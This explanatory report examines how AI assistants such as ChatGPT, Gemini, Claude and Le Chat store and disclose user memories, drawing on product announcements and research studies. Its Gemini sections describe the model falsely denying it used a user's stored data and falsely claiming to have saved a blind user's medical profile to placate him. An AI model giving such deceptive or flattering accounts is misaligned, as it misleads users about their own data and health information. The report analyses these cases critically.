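
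### A list of sources under the answer

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model, and ChatGPT gained a label linking an answer to the memories behind it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the model drew more actively on past chats, saved files and connected Gmail accounts, and that ChatGPT would show users any of this context it used.

The user can tap a Sources button below the answer to see a list, which may include past chats, saved memories, files, emails and custom instructions (standing requests the user wrote herself). She can open some entries, correct or delete others, and mark an entry as irrelevant. If ChatGPT proposed an afternoon train, Ruth might find the chat about the late report in the list and work out why.

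The sources shown there vary by plan and country. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), reports that in June they could include past chats, saved memories and custom instructions for free users. For Plus and Pro subscribers, they could also include files and Gmail, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

OpenAI warns that Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", and some gaps are probably unavoidable. A model processes everything in its context together, so it is hard to tell which of several hundred remembered sentences changed the reply. Memory can also change a web search, for instance by adding the user's location or diet to the query, and so affect which facts the model finds.

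OpenAI's help page does not explain how ChatGPT compiles the list. A list of everything the software put into the context would be complete but include many items that made no difference. A list generated by the model of what it used may omit something important or include something irrelevant. VentureBeat describes Sources as "model-reported context" and warns that companies that already log what their systems retrieve could end up with two conflicting records. Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the security firm HiddenLayer, told the outlet that for companies the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

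The list also disappears when the user shares a conversation through a link. This protects Ruth, who may not want a colleague to see the titles of her old chats. But if she shares a comparison of hotels for the trade fair, the colleague can't tell that Ruth's health affected the ranking.

### Dreaming and the memory summary

"Dreaming" is OpenAI's name for a background process that reads many of a user's conversations and writes a synthesized profile from them. OpenAI released the first version in April 2025 with the chat-history feature that Willison disliked. It relaunched dreaming on 4 June 2026, initially for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the new version can work without saved memories, which the old one could only supplement. It also updates entries, so a plan to visit Singapore in July becomes a past trip after July. OpenAI had cut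 the computing power that dreaming needs to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer to free users.

The relaunch added a page called the memory summary. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, where users can choose "Make a correction" or "Don't mention this again". The page is meant to complement Sources, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Users can get an overview from the summary and use Sources to look into a single answer. They could now read an official account of their profiles, whereas a year earlier Willison had to use a trick to extract his.

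That account is still some distance from what the model reads. The table follows Ruth's remark through the system, with invented entries.

| Layer | What it might contain | What Ruth can see |
|---|---|---|
| Past chat | "I've had three migraines this month" | The whole conversation |
| Synthesized profile | "Chronic migraine; avoid early starts" | Only what the summary or the model tells her |
| Memory summary | "Prefers to travel later in the day" | The full page, which may omit details |
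| Sources | The chat about the late report | A list that may be incomplete |

The error in this example is the word "chronic", which appears only in the layer she cannot open. OpenAI says that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary" or from sources it does not display individually. OpenAI does not define "unsuitable", but if the word covers sensitive subjects, the summary may leave out the inferred attributes that users would most want to check.

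The option "Don't mention this again" can also mislead users. OpenAI explains that it reduces future references to a piece of information but does not delete the source. It suits someone who wants no reminders of a former partner, and one of OpenAI's examples of a preference is "don't bring up Stan again". But Ruth might choose it for her migraines and believe she had deleted the information. Each later conversation that didn't mention them would seem to confirm this. A line beside the option saying that the original chat remains would prevent the mistake.

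To remove every mention of her migraines, she would have to check the summary, her saved memories, her current and archived chats, her files and any connected apps. Turning memory off would not be enough, because her old chats would remain and ChatGPT could create new memories from them if she turned memory on again. It also would not stop OpenAI's limited safety uses of context.

Dreaming has weakened the "Memory updated" notice that OpenAI added in 2024, because a background process has no obvious moment in the conversation at which to show it. OpenAI's announcement mentions no alert when the process adds, rewrites or drops something. *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a user's post on OpenAI's community forum, complains that facts users deliberately saved no longer stay saved as they did under the old system. The software may now treat a fact as stale and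 revise it without notice, the post argues, and the user cannot pin it.

OpenAI partly addresses this by letting some users switch back to the older list of saved memories. 爱范儿 reports that this list has a version history, so users can view and restore earlier versions. The summary shows when it last changed, but a record of what changed would be more useful to someone trying to catch an error.

### Three measures of memory

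OpenAI evaluated the 2024, 2025 and 2026 systems on three abilities. The recall test uses prompts that require a fact about the user, such as which accessories would fit "my photography setup", and rewards answers that use the right fact correctly. The preference test checks whether answers respect what the user has said, for example by giving a vegetarian only vegetarian meals. For the test of staying current, OpenAI chose prompts whose correct answer depends on how much time has passed. 爱范儿 reports these success rates:

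| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, especially in staying current, which the 2024 system hardly managed. But none of the tests measures whether ChatGPT tells users when it is relying on memory. An answer that just lists vegetarian meals would do as well on the preference test as one that adds "I've kept these vegetarian because you told me you don't eat meat". ChatGPT's scores could therefore have risen this much without users learning anything more about when it used memory.

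The remaining errors make disclosure more valuable. In 2026 the system still failed about a quarter of the tests of keeping memories current and more than a quarter of the preference tests. The test prompts were designed to depend on memory, so errors will be less frequent in ordinary conversations. A user can correct a mistaken assumption more easily if it appears in the answer. In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user who has come home from Singapore asks for takeaway food, and the answer begins with the time in Singapore, so the user can see the mistake immediately. An outdated memory of the user's budget or diet could distort a list of restaurants without leaving any such clue.

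ChatGPT mentions remembered details in all three answers OpenAI presents as good uses of memory. Asked to plan some free days in Singapore, it begins "I'll build this around your known constraints" and lists an interest in wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning and a taste for quiet dinners. It later advises against some food stalls because the user dislikes cramped seating. The user can tell which details shaped the plan without opening Sources, but not whether she stated each one or the system inferred it. OpenAI chose these examples for an announcement, so they don't show how often ChatGPT does this in practice. The October 2026 Model Spec advises caution about mentioning context, which may make such openings rarer.

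### What other assistants offer

The French company Mistral made a much stronger promise for its assistant, Le Chat. *Make Memory work for you* (2025) told users, "You'll always know when memory is being used." Mistral said Le Chat would show what it was recalling, where the information came from and why it was relevant, with links that the company compared to clickable receipts. Le Chat saves information automatically, as ChatGPT does, so the promise is more about telling users when memories are used than when they are saved.

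Mistral said users it talked to wanted transparency, control and focus, and quoted one as saying, "I need a hammer, not a friend." However, the same announcement lists "clearer visibility into what memory was used and when" among improvements still to come. That is hard to reconcile with the word "always", and Mistral published no test of how often the links appeared or whether they were complete.

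| Assistant | Sign that it is using memory | What the user can inspect or control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2026) | Sources may appear below an answer | Memory summary, saved memories and project-only memory | Summary and Sources may both be incomplete |
| Claude (August 2026) | Visible searches and links to past chats | Memories by topic, each open to editing or deletion | Under the new design, deleting a chat leaves its memories |
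| Gemini (2026) | The model tries to mention or explain what it took from connected apps | Which apps to connect, and whether to save activity | The explanation may not appear |
| Le Chat (September 2025) | A promise always to show the memory and its source | Individual memories, incognito chats and export | Mistral was still working on a clearer view of past use |

Claude's memory consists of topic files that the model writes. Users can read the files themselves, not just a summary of them, which makes it easier to find attributes the model has inferred. By default, Claude's memory excludes health, religion and political views, so there is less to disclose.

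Even so, a list of memories cannot show which of them affected a particular answer. Tom's Guide's *Claude's new memory feature solves my biggest AI frustration* recommends asking Claude at the start of a project to separate what it takes from memory from what it is assuming. This is good advice for any assistant, but the user has to think to ask, and the reply is reliable only if the model can describe its own workings accurately. Gemini's users depend on such replies whenever it fails to explain how it used their apps.

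### A quiet label or a spoken sentence

A label such as Sources has several advantages over a sentence in the answer. It takes up almost no space, whereas explaining each use of memory would soon become tiresome. It can lead the user to the original chat or email, so she can check it. It also keeps private details off the screen until she taps it, which helps if a colleague is sitting beside her. With a label, the answer doesn't have to mention past conversations, and Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) notes that it can be unsettling when a chatbot brings them up.

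But Axios also sees a benefit in this, because it reminds users that AI services may store every prompt. It gives an example in which mentioning the past was useful. A nurse had suggested four vaccinations to a ChatGPT user named Wadsworth Kaplan. ChatGPT recommended five, and said the extra one was based on lab results Kaplan had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. Because the answer included the reason, the nurse could assess the recommendation immediately. If the lab results had appeared only in a list under the answer, patient and nurse might not have known why ChatGPT recommended a fifth vaccine.

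A label helps only if people open it. OpenAI can presumably count how often they do, but neither its help page nor its June 2026 announcement gives a figure. Indirect evidence suggests that many users will miss information they have to look for. OpenAI added the "Memory updated" notice after feedback from testers who already had a settings page, and Learn Prompting gave directions to the menu for managing memories because it "can be easy to miss". Both examples concern settings, though, and people may well click a button directly below an answer more often.

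The earlier test for speaking up can show how much the missing figure matters. Telling the user in a sentence spares her *p* × *s* − *c* on average, which is the expected harm of silence minus the harm of interrupting her. A label interrupts hardly anyone, but it helps only if she opens the list and the list contains the item that matters. Let *q* be the chance that she opens it and *k* the chance that the item is there. The label then spares her about *q* × *k* × *p* × *s*.

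For Ruth's afternoon train, *p* × *s* was 9 minutes and *c* was 0.25, so a sentence saves her 8.75 minutes. If she opens Sources one time in twenty and the list contains the relevant chat four times in five, the label saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 9, or 0.36 minutes. Even with a complete list, she would have to open it 97% of the time for the label to save as much time as the sentence.

For small matters, however, a label is better than a sentence. When ChatGPT gives a recipe in metric units because she once asked for them, *p* × *s* is only 0.15 minutes, so a sentence would take more of her time than it saved. A label is also better when a colleague can see the screen and she would lose 30 minutes to an interruption, as long as she can open the list later in private.

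These numbers are invented, and they leave out one benefit of the label. Even if Ruth never taps it, she may notice it and realize that ChatGPT has used something about her. After a few weeks of seeing it, she would be less likely to think that every chat starts blank, which lowers *p* for the whole profile. She still would not know that a remark about migraines had changed her train. When a choice affects her health, money or plans, the model should give the reason in the answer, and the label can give the source.

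## Gemini's false answers about its own memory

A user who sees no label under an answer, or doesn't trust the label, can ask the assistant whether it used anything it remembers about her. Google now encourages Gemini users to ask. In November 2025 a developer asked Gemini such a question and got a false answer.

### A conversation about Alembic

The developer, who posts as JakaJancar, published the exchange as *I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up*. In an answer, Gemini had mentioned that he had previously used Alembic, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. That information came from outside the conversation, but when he asked about it, Gemini denied having it. The post set off a long argument on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and the site frontpage reproduces the argument.

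He then opened the reasoning that Gemini displays alongside an answer. It included the statement "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence" and a plan to acknowledge only what he had said in the current conversation and to offer "a helpful and apologetic explanation".

Gemini's denial went further than this plan required. A model that may neither confirm nor deny something can decline to answer, which would have annoyed the developer but not misinformed them. Even if Google had ordered complete confidentiality about memory, the order as Gemini had restated it did not require a false statement.

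The developer later added in the discussion that he had not meant to accuse Google of covering anything up, only Gemini "in this specific conversation".

### What Google had told users by then

Google publicly announced Gemini's memory features. In February 2025, Citron (2025), a product director at Google, announced that paying subscribers could have Gemini recall past chats, and that it "may indicate" when it had used them. In August, Google announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that Gemini would learn users' preferences from past chats and apply them without being asked. For example, it might plan a birthday party around the hero of a comic book the user had once discussed.

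The August setting was on by default. Google explained how to turn it off and offered temporary chats that would not influence later ones, but did not say in the announcement how users could recognize an answer that drew on their history. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the setting was rolling out to free and paying users in selected countries, whereas Google's later announcement for Canada, *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, describes the 2025 launch as one for paying subscribers. The developer wrote that he knew about the feature "now", which suggests that he learned of it from this conversation.

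Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Previous chats" label, listed among the sources below an answer that referred to old conversations. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar label for saved memories. Google warns on both pages that Gemini may display these labels incorrectly. If Gemini denies using old chats or saved memories, a user who sees a label can at least weigh it against the denial.

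Nobody identifying themselves as a Google employee replied in the discussion, though one participant asked for "a candid explanation from Google on this logic".

### Tact, contradiction, fault or secrecy

The mildest explanation is that Google had told Gemini to use memory tactfully and the model applied the instruction too broadly. One commenter imagined asking what to feed a dog and being told that, "according to your `user_context`", the dog is a husky. A company might reasonably forbid the model from mentioning the context unless the user brings it up first. The developer had asked about Gemini's previous answer without using the word "context", so a model following such a rule literally could have continued to avoid mentioning it.

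Such an instruction would let Gemini mention Alembic but not say how it knew about it. That would be hard to sustain, because a user who sees an unexplained personal detail is likely to ask where it came from, and Gemini would not be allowed to answer.

Another commenter thought the instructions contradicted one another. In this commenter's view, Google told Gemini not to refer to memory unless asked and never to reveal that it existed, but still put the memories into the context, where they were bound to affect the answers. Gemini then could not have answered "how did you know that?" truthfully and informatively without breaking the rules. Contradictory rules would need rewriting, whereas a clearer exception for direct questions would help if Gemini had misread a sensible rule.

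The developer's phrasing of his question may also have contributed. Language models continue a text to fit what came before. One participant suggested that the question made Gemini look like someone caught misbehaving, and that the model then produced what such a character would say.

Several people called it a bug. One explanation was that the developer had turned memory off, but Google's software supplied his profile anyway, with a note not to use it. Nothing he wrote supports this, and memory was on by default. A better explanation relies on the fact that some assistants discard a model's reasoning after each answer to save space. If Gemini's context no longer contained either its reasoning for mentioning Alembic or the record, its denial was an honest mistake. But the displayed reasoning fits this explanation poorly, because it refers to knowledge whose source the model must not reveal.

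The most serious charge is that Google intended the secrecy. Google had announced the feature, let users turn it on or off and documented its labels, so it can hardly have hoped to hide that Gemini has a memory. It might still have wanted individual conversations to feel natural, and one commenter saw a commercial motive in not making people "feel weird". The public evidence is consistent with such a motive but can also be explained without it.

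The most likely cause seems to be a badly written or misinterpreted instruction not to mention the source. Some participants objected to calling this "lying" because they regard it as pattern generation. Another replied that a customer service worker who lies on an employer's orders shares the blame with the employer. Google trains Gemini and writes its instructions, so it is responsible for the denial under any of these explanations, whether or not the model shares the blame.

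### Why the displayed reasoning settles little

A model generates its reasoning in the same way as its answers and can invent things in either, so Gemini's reference to "the boundaries of my rules" in its reasoning doesn't prove that Google had imposed a rule of silence. When a commenter asked Gemini why a rabbit kept returning to one spot on his lawn, its reasoning called the rabbit, which it had never seen, "a charming sight" and described the lawn as if it were Gemini's own.

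Users may also be reading a summary of Gemini's reasoning rather than the full text. Google's developer documentation, *Gemini thinking*, describes the output as "thought summaries", and its consumer documentation, *Personalized help from Gemini*, also refers to a summary. A summary can omit an important qualification. For example, "I should not name the source unless he asks about memory" could be shortened to "I cannot name the source", which would justify a very different reply.

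A model's reasoning influences the answer it then writes, so the sentence about not confirming or denying probably made Gemini more likely to conceal. The text alone doesn't show where that sentence came from. Google might have written such a rule into the system prompt. Training might have given the model a general habit of protecting its instructions, which it then extended to facts about the user. Or the model might have made the rule up on the spot. All three would produce much the same text, and only repeated trials with and without a given instruction could distinguish them.

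Google presents this display as a safeguard, saying that its thinking model "can show you when your personal context was used". In the developer's case, the display did show this, but it contradicted Gemini's answer. Both came from the same model, and he had good reason to believe the displayed reasoning over the answer only because Gemini had already mentioned Alembic.

One participant in the discussion claimed to have extracted the hidden material. He described almost 3,000 words containing recent messages, a summary of the past year and more than 30 dated facts, some marked as prohibited. He said that asking Gemini to forget something only added a note telling the model not to mention it. Another participant objected that the text did not establish how deletion works, and pointed to Google's page for deleting chats. The first participant could not repeat the extraction a few hours later,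 and conceded that he could not rule out that Gemini had invented the text. Google has not confirmed it either. The text may be genuine, but it is not reliable enough to use as evidence of what Google told its model.

### The case for using memory silently

People who know each other well don't explain how they know what they know about each other. A friend choosing a restaurant avoids the steakhouse without mentioning that she remembers a remark from March about giving up meat. An assistant that began every suggestion by explaining where it came from would sound stilted.

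Privacy is a stronger reason for discretion. One commenter imagined a user asking a question in front of other people and hearing the assistant mention his history of suicidal thoughts and his plans to leave his partner. Another pointed out that people paste answers into emails and documents, where a personal reference could reach strangers. When people share an account, the assistant may draw on one person's history while answering another. Discretion protects people in all these situations, so an instruction to be discreet is not a sign of bad faith.

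Discretion also makes mistakes harder to notice, as with ChatGPT's outdated memories. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists errors that Google expects from Gemini when it draws on a user's email, photos and other data. The model may conclude that a user loves heavy metal from a receipt for concert tickets she bought for her brother. If she has a marathon coming up and asks about socks, it may consider only running socks. It can also miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner.

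Venkatachary describes an indicator that may read "Personalizing" while Gemini retrieves personal information. Like ChatGPT's Sources label, it can show that memory is in use without showing what the memory contains.

### Why a sincere question changes the duty

Tact is about what to bring up. A user who asks how the assistant knew something has already brought it up, so a one-sentence answer is no more stilted than her question.

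When other people are present, an assistant still has reason to withhold the details of what it remembers, but not to deny that it remembers something. Suppose Ruth asks, with a colleague beside her, whether her afternoon train has anything to do with what the assistant knows about her. It can reply, "Yes, I used something from an earlier chat. I can tell you what it was now or later." The colleague learns that the assistant has a memory, and Ruth decides whether to continue. Even this much care was unnecessary in the developer's case, since having used Alembic isn't embarrassing.

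Surprises on a shared account are harder to handle. Suppose a woman plans a party with the assistant and tells it to keep the plan secret, and her husband later asks whether she has been planning anything. Answering "I can't discuss that" might give the party away. The assistant can avoid this by always declining to discuss one person's conversations with another, so that a refusal doesn't suggest a secret. It would have to follow this policy before the husband asks, but it would never need to lie.

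The word "sincere" matters. If a user asks Gemini to play a stranger who has never met her, and then asks in the game whether they have met, Gemini doesn't deceive anyone by answering "no".

Companies' own published memory rules would not permit the November answer. When Google let Gemini draw on connected apps in January 2026, it promised that the model would avoid "proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health" but would discuss such data if the user asked. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec similarly calls for caution about mentioning context but requires complete and correct answers to questions about that context. Both rules appeared after the incident, and neither is evidence of what Gemini's instructions contained at the time.

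A false denial also damages later answers, including the true ones. Reporting on the extension of past-chat memory to free users, Li (2026), in *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users*, notes that people can ask Gemini, "Did you use any info from past chats". How much a "no" is worth depends on how often the model says it when the truth is yes. Let *u* be the share of such questions in which the model did use memory, *f* the rate at which it then says no, and *t* the rate at which it says no when it did not use memory. The chance that a "no" is false is

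*u* × *f* ÷ (*u* × *f* + (1 − *u*) × *t*).

Suppose Ruth asks 100 times, that memory affected the answer on 50 of those occasions, and that the model correctly says no on 45 of the other 50. Then *u* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the answer loses its value:

| How often the model denies real use (*f*) | False "no" answers | True "no" answers | Chance that a "no" is false |
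|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 20% | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 60% | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 90% | 45 | 45 | 50% |

In the bottom row, Ruth learns nothing by asking, because a "no" leaves her estimate at the 50% she started with. She also can't tell which row she is in, so a few publicized denials could reasonably make her distrust all of them. Even a model that never conceals anything will give some wrong answers. Venkatachary warns that Gemini may not show people all the personal information they ask for, because it may not have retrieved everything relevant.

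### Medical details that Gemini had not saved

The opposite error became public in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Google’s Gemini admitted lying to placate a user*, summarizing an investigation by The Register, a retired software tester who is legally blind and has complex post-traumatic stress disorder had set up a medical profile in Gemini. When he asked the model, Gemini 3 Flash, whether it had stored his medical information for future use, it claimed that it had. When he challenged this, it admitted making this up to "placate" him.

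A false assurance of this kind can do more harm than the denial about Alembic. A person who believes an assistant has saved his conditions may stop repeating them, and then follow its advice in a new chat on the assumption that it took them into account. He may also stop keeping his own list. Google's help page explains how to view saved information in settings, but a user with little or no sight may find that harder than asking, so a reliable spoken answer matters more to him.

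The model attributed its claim to a weighting mechanism that favoured pleasing the user over telling the truth. That explanation needs as much caution as the displayed reasoning about Alembic. Gemini cannot inspect its own weights, and it was answering a man who had just accused it of misleading him, so the explanation may itself have been an attempt to please him. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it is a common fault in language models. It could explain both incidents. The tester presumably hoped that Gemini had saved his profile, and it said it had, while the developer seemed to object to Gemini knowing about him, and it said it did not. If an assistant answers according to what the user seems to want, its answers are not evidence of what the record contains.

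Claims about saving are easier to get right than claims about influence, because the surrounding software either saves something or doesn't. The software can return a confirmation to the model, and the model can be trained to write "saved" only when it has one. Without one, it should tell the user that it has no confirmation and remind them that the chat may remain in their history.

He reported the behaviour to Google's AI Vulnerability Rewards Program, which pays people who find security flaws. Google replied that such misleading responses do not qualify and should go through its product feedback channels. The classification is defensible, since these programs exist mainly for flaws an attacker could exploit. But product feedback is a poor way to report a fault that can mislead users about what health information their assistant has stored.

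Google has since begun giving users ways to check what Gemini remembers without asking it. In late October 2026, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember* (Oberoi, 2026) reported an unfinished settings page for text and images that users had told Gemini to keep. Until then, the easiest way to check those items was to ask Gemini. Two weeks later, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported the release of a page where users can see, correct and delete what Gemini remembers about them. Google officially offers the page to adults in the United States with a paid AI plan, though it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country. If the page had existed a year earlier, the developer might have found Alembic there.

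Users can also test a suspicious answer without asking the model to explain itself. Since January 2026, Google has let people who connect their apps regenerate a response without personalization. If Alembic appears only in the original response, memory is the likely reason. Answers vary between attempts, so a single comparison can mislead, and repeating it is worthwhile when the result matters.

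## What 80 users' stored memories contained, and what users expect

An assistant's memory page shows a user what it has stored about her, but not whether that is typical of what assistants store about people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigated what ChatGPT stores, using the histories of 80 people. Providers rarely open such records to researchers, so the team relied on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The team recruited regular ChatGPT users through the research website Prolific, and these users requested their histories from OpenAI and donated them.

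ChatGPT's exported history includes a record of each saved memory. The researchers collected 2,050 of these records from 1,058 conversations and matched each one to the message that had prompted it. Fifteen of the 80 people had no saved memories, so the results describe the other 65, who had about 32 each on average.

### Who decided what to save

The researchers searched the prompting messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget" to find out how many memories users had asked for. They found requests for only 84 memories, or 4%, made by 25 people. ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. A word search can miss a request such as "from now on, call me Sam", but even if it missed half of the requests, users would have asked for only 8% of the memories.

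A larger collection gives a similar result. Kiran Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analysed 12,112 memories from 766 people and found signs of a user request in 0.6% of them. The Columbia Journalism Review contrasted the 96% figure with OpenAI's memory documentation, which uses the phrase "You're in control" five times. Users had some control because they could read and delete saved memories, but for nearly all memories, that control began only after ChatGPT had written them.

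### What the notes contained

Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label each memory using the GDPR's definitions. It labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data, which includes ordinary details such as a name or an occupation, and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. Over half of the participants had at least one memory with specially protected data, and 35% had one about their health.

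OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. The 7% is a better test of that than the 28%, which includes names and jobs that OpenAI had not promised to avoid. The Columbia Journalism Review therefore overstated the conflict when it described the 28% as sensitive data that OpenAI's own policy ruled out. The 7% is about 144 memories, and the word search found only 84 requests to remember anything. If the labels and the word search are right, ChatGPT stored at least 60 or so of the sensitive memories without being asked.

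The labels are the weaker of the two. When two of the researchers checked 100 memories by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74% on average. Mistakes matter most for a rare category. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary memories, about two-fifths of the 7% would be errors. The check also covered only memories in English, although many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

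In the study, 52% of memories contained psychological information, such as a participant's fear of failure in making career decisions. The researchers counted any reference to a mental state, so this figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT drew conclusions about someone's mind. Of the psychological memories, 73% referred to desires, a category that includes preferences and goals, so a note that a user wants short answers could qualify. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological memories, or about 7% of all memories.

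Garimella likewise judged about 65% of the larger collection to be mundane. The rest included 23 memories with medical records, some listing drugs and doses, and two with a working password or access token that a user had pasted in to get help. Another 703 memories identified people other than the user, such as children, former partners and colleagues. If ChatGPT noted that Ruth's manager is strict about late reports, telling Ruth about the memory would not help the manager, who can't open Ruth's settings. Garimella labeled the memories with GPT-5, a newer model, and calls the analysis a first pass, so the counts of rare items are rough.

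Neither collection represents ChatGPT's users as a whole. Of the 80 people in the smaller one, 58 were men and only two were over 65. People with the most to hide may also have been unwilling to donate their chats, in which case the true share of sensitive memories would be higher.

### How closely the notes followed what people said

On average, 84% of the words in a memory also occurred somewhere in the user's history. Dash and colleagues conclude from this that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had written, but word overlap is a looser measure than that. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." Most of those words could appear in his history even if he had been choosing music for someone else. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that prompted it, the average fell to 47%. The full history also included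 earlier memories, so a mistake ChatGPT had already saved could count as support for a later memory.

A separate test is more informative. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history:

| Relation to what the user wrote | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

When the researchers rated a small sample themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time. Some of the "unsupported" memories were probably correct, because ChatGPT had taken them from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Even so, about seven of the average participant's 32 memories went beyond what that person had typed.

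These findings cover only saved memories, which users could read in full. The study did not examine the profile that ChatGPT synthesizes from past chats. That profile compresses much more material, so it probably contains a larger share of inferences.

### A warning before the message goes out

Dash and colleagues propose a tool called Attribution Shield. Before the user sends a message, it predicts the memory ChatGPT might write, warns them if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For instance, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for quitting strategies. The researchers built versions of the tool from three openly available models, either by training them on about 87 messages from five users or by putting ten examples in the prompt.

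The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions more private than the originals, and two of the researchers judged ChatGPT's answers to be as useful as before in about nine cases out of ten. The sample is small, and the team that designed the tool also rated it.

Attribution Shield would have suited Ruth when she asked for help with her email. If it had warned her that ChatGPT might save "Ruth gets migraines", she could have deleted the remark without making the email any worse. It works badly when the answer depends on personal details. In another of the study's examples, a woman worried about diabetes describes her weight, her symptoms and a blood test result. Asking a general question about diabetes instead would keep those details out of memory, but the model would have to answer without them.

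The prediction is more useful than the rewording because a provider could show the user the proposed memory and let her refuse it, while the model still answered her original question. Claude shows a similar notice when it stores a sensitive topic, but the notice appears as the note is saved rather than before.

### What users believe about memory

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about its memory. Compared with human memory, ChatGPT's memory seemed to them unforgetting, detailed, accurate and unemotional. They thought both kinds of memory help build relationships. But when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them, most found it worse than they had expected, which the researchers call a negative expectancy violation. The users wanted memory to be easier to see, understand and control.

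*AI Never Forgets* suggests that knowing about a memory feature does not prepare people for what it contains. For a rough comparison, 15 of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of how personal information affects AI-assisted programming, knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, and 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. A general announcement would have informed the five who did not know this, but it would have done little for the interviewees in *AI Never Forgets*, who were surprised by the contents.

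In the test for when an assistant should speak, *p* is the chance that the user is unaware of a record or its use. Given these findings, *p* for a particular note should probably be much higher than a provider might assume for someone who has seen a pop-up about memory. Some participants in *Biased or Personalized?* said that they might be more selective about what they shared with ChatGPT after looking at their memories, so the contents of the list were material for these people at least.

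Interviews with 20 people can't establish how common these reactions are, but they can show where users' beliefs are wrong. The belief that ChatGPT's memory is accurate and never forgets fits poorly with the evidence. About 9% of the saved memories in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had weak or no support, and memory systems regularly fail to find what they have stored.

### Stored, retrieved and used

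*Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens. On LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests assistants on long chat histories, the system studied stored an average of 487 items and could place six in the model's context. Of the 113 items identified as necessary for correct answers, the search never retrieved 61 (54%) for the questions that depended on them. The failure rate was 67% on a second benchmark, LoCoMo, and 28% in Mem0, a memory system already in use.

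Behnam and Wang express the influence of a stored item as a product:

effect of a memory = chance that the search retrieves it × its effect once retrieved.

Suppose Ruth's settings page lists two notes, "gets migraines" and "prefers short answers", which look equally important there. The search retrieves the first in 5% of her chats, and it changes the answer in 80% of those, so it affects 4% of her chats. The second is included in every chat and changes half of the answers.

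Ruth can therefore see from a list of stored items what could come up and what she might want to delete. To see what the model was given when it chose her train, she needs a list of the items the software retrieved for that answer. Only a comparison of answers written with and without the note about her migraines could show whether the note affected the answer.

Behnam and Wang made this comparison systematically by reserving some places in the context for randomly chosen items and observing how the answers changed. They then scored how well this separated needed items from unneeded ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their method scored 0.66, against 0.54 for a method that added and removed items in storage without controlling the search. On LoCoMo, it scored 0.78 when they measured each item's effect separately for each question, but only 0.58 when they averaged over questions.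 A provider thus couldn't solve the problem by marking some memories as important on the settings page, because a note that is irrelevant to a recipe may be crucial to a travel plan.

The 54% does not apply directly to ChatGPT. The benchmark system had to choose six items from hundreds, whereas ChatGPT's original saved memories all entered the context of later chats, so no search could miss them.

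### Facts that the model works out for itself

A model can also use information about a person that isn't on any list, by inferring it from the text it is given. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, income and sex. The best model's first guesses matched the researchers' labels about 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer comes from Melbourne, where these turns are common. Anonymization software did not prevent such inferences, because the models used local slang and other clues the software left in.

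Staab and colleagues were mainly worried about outsiders who collect people's posts. A year later, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot infers traits of its own user. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the user's likely age, gender, education and social class from the numbers that an open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, computes while processing a conversation. Changing those numbers changed the model's answers. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed the numbers to indicate a low social class, it said there were no direct flights.

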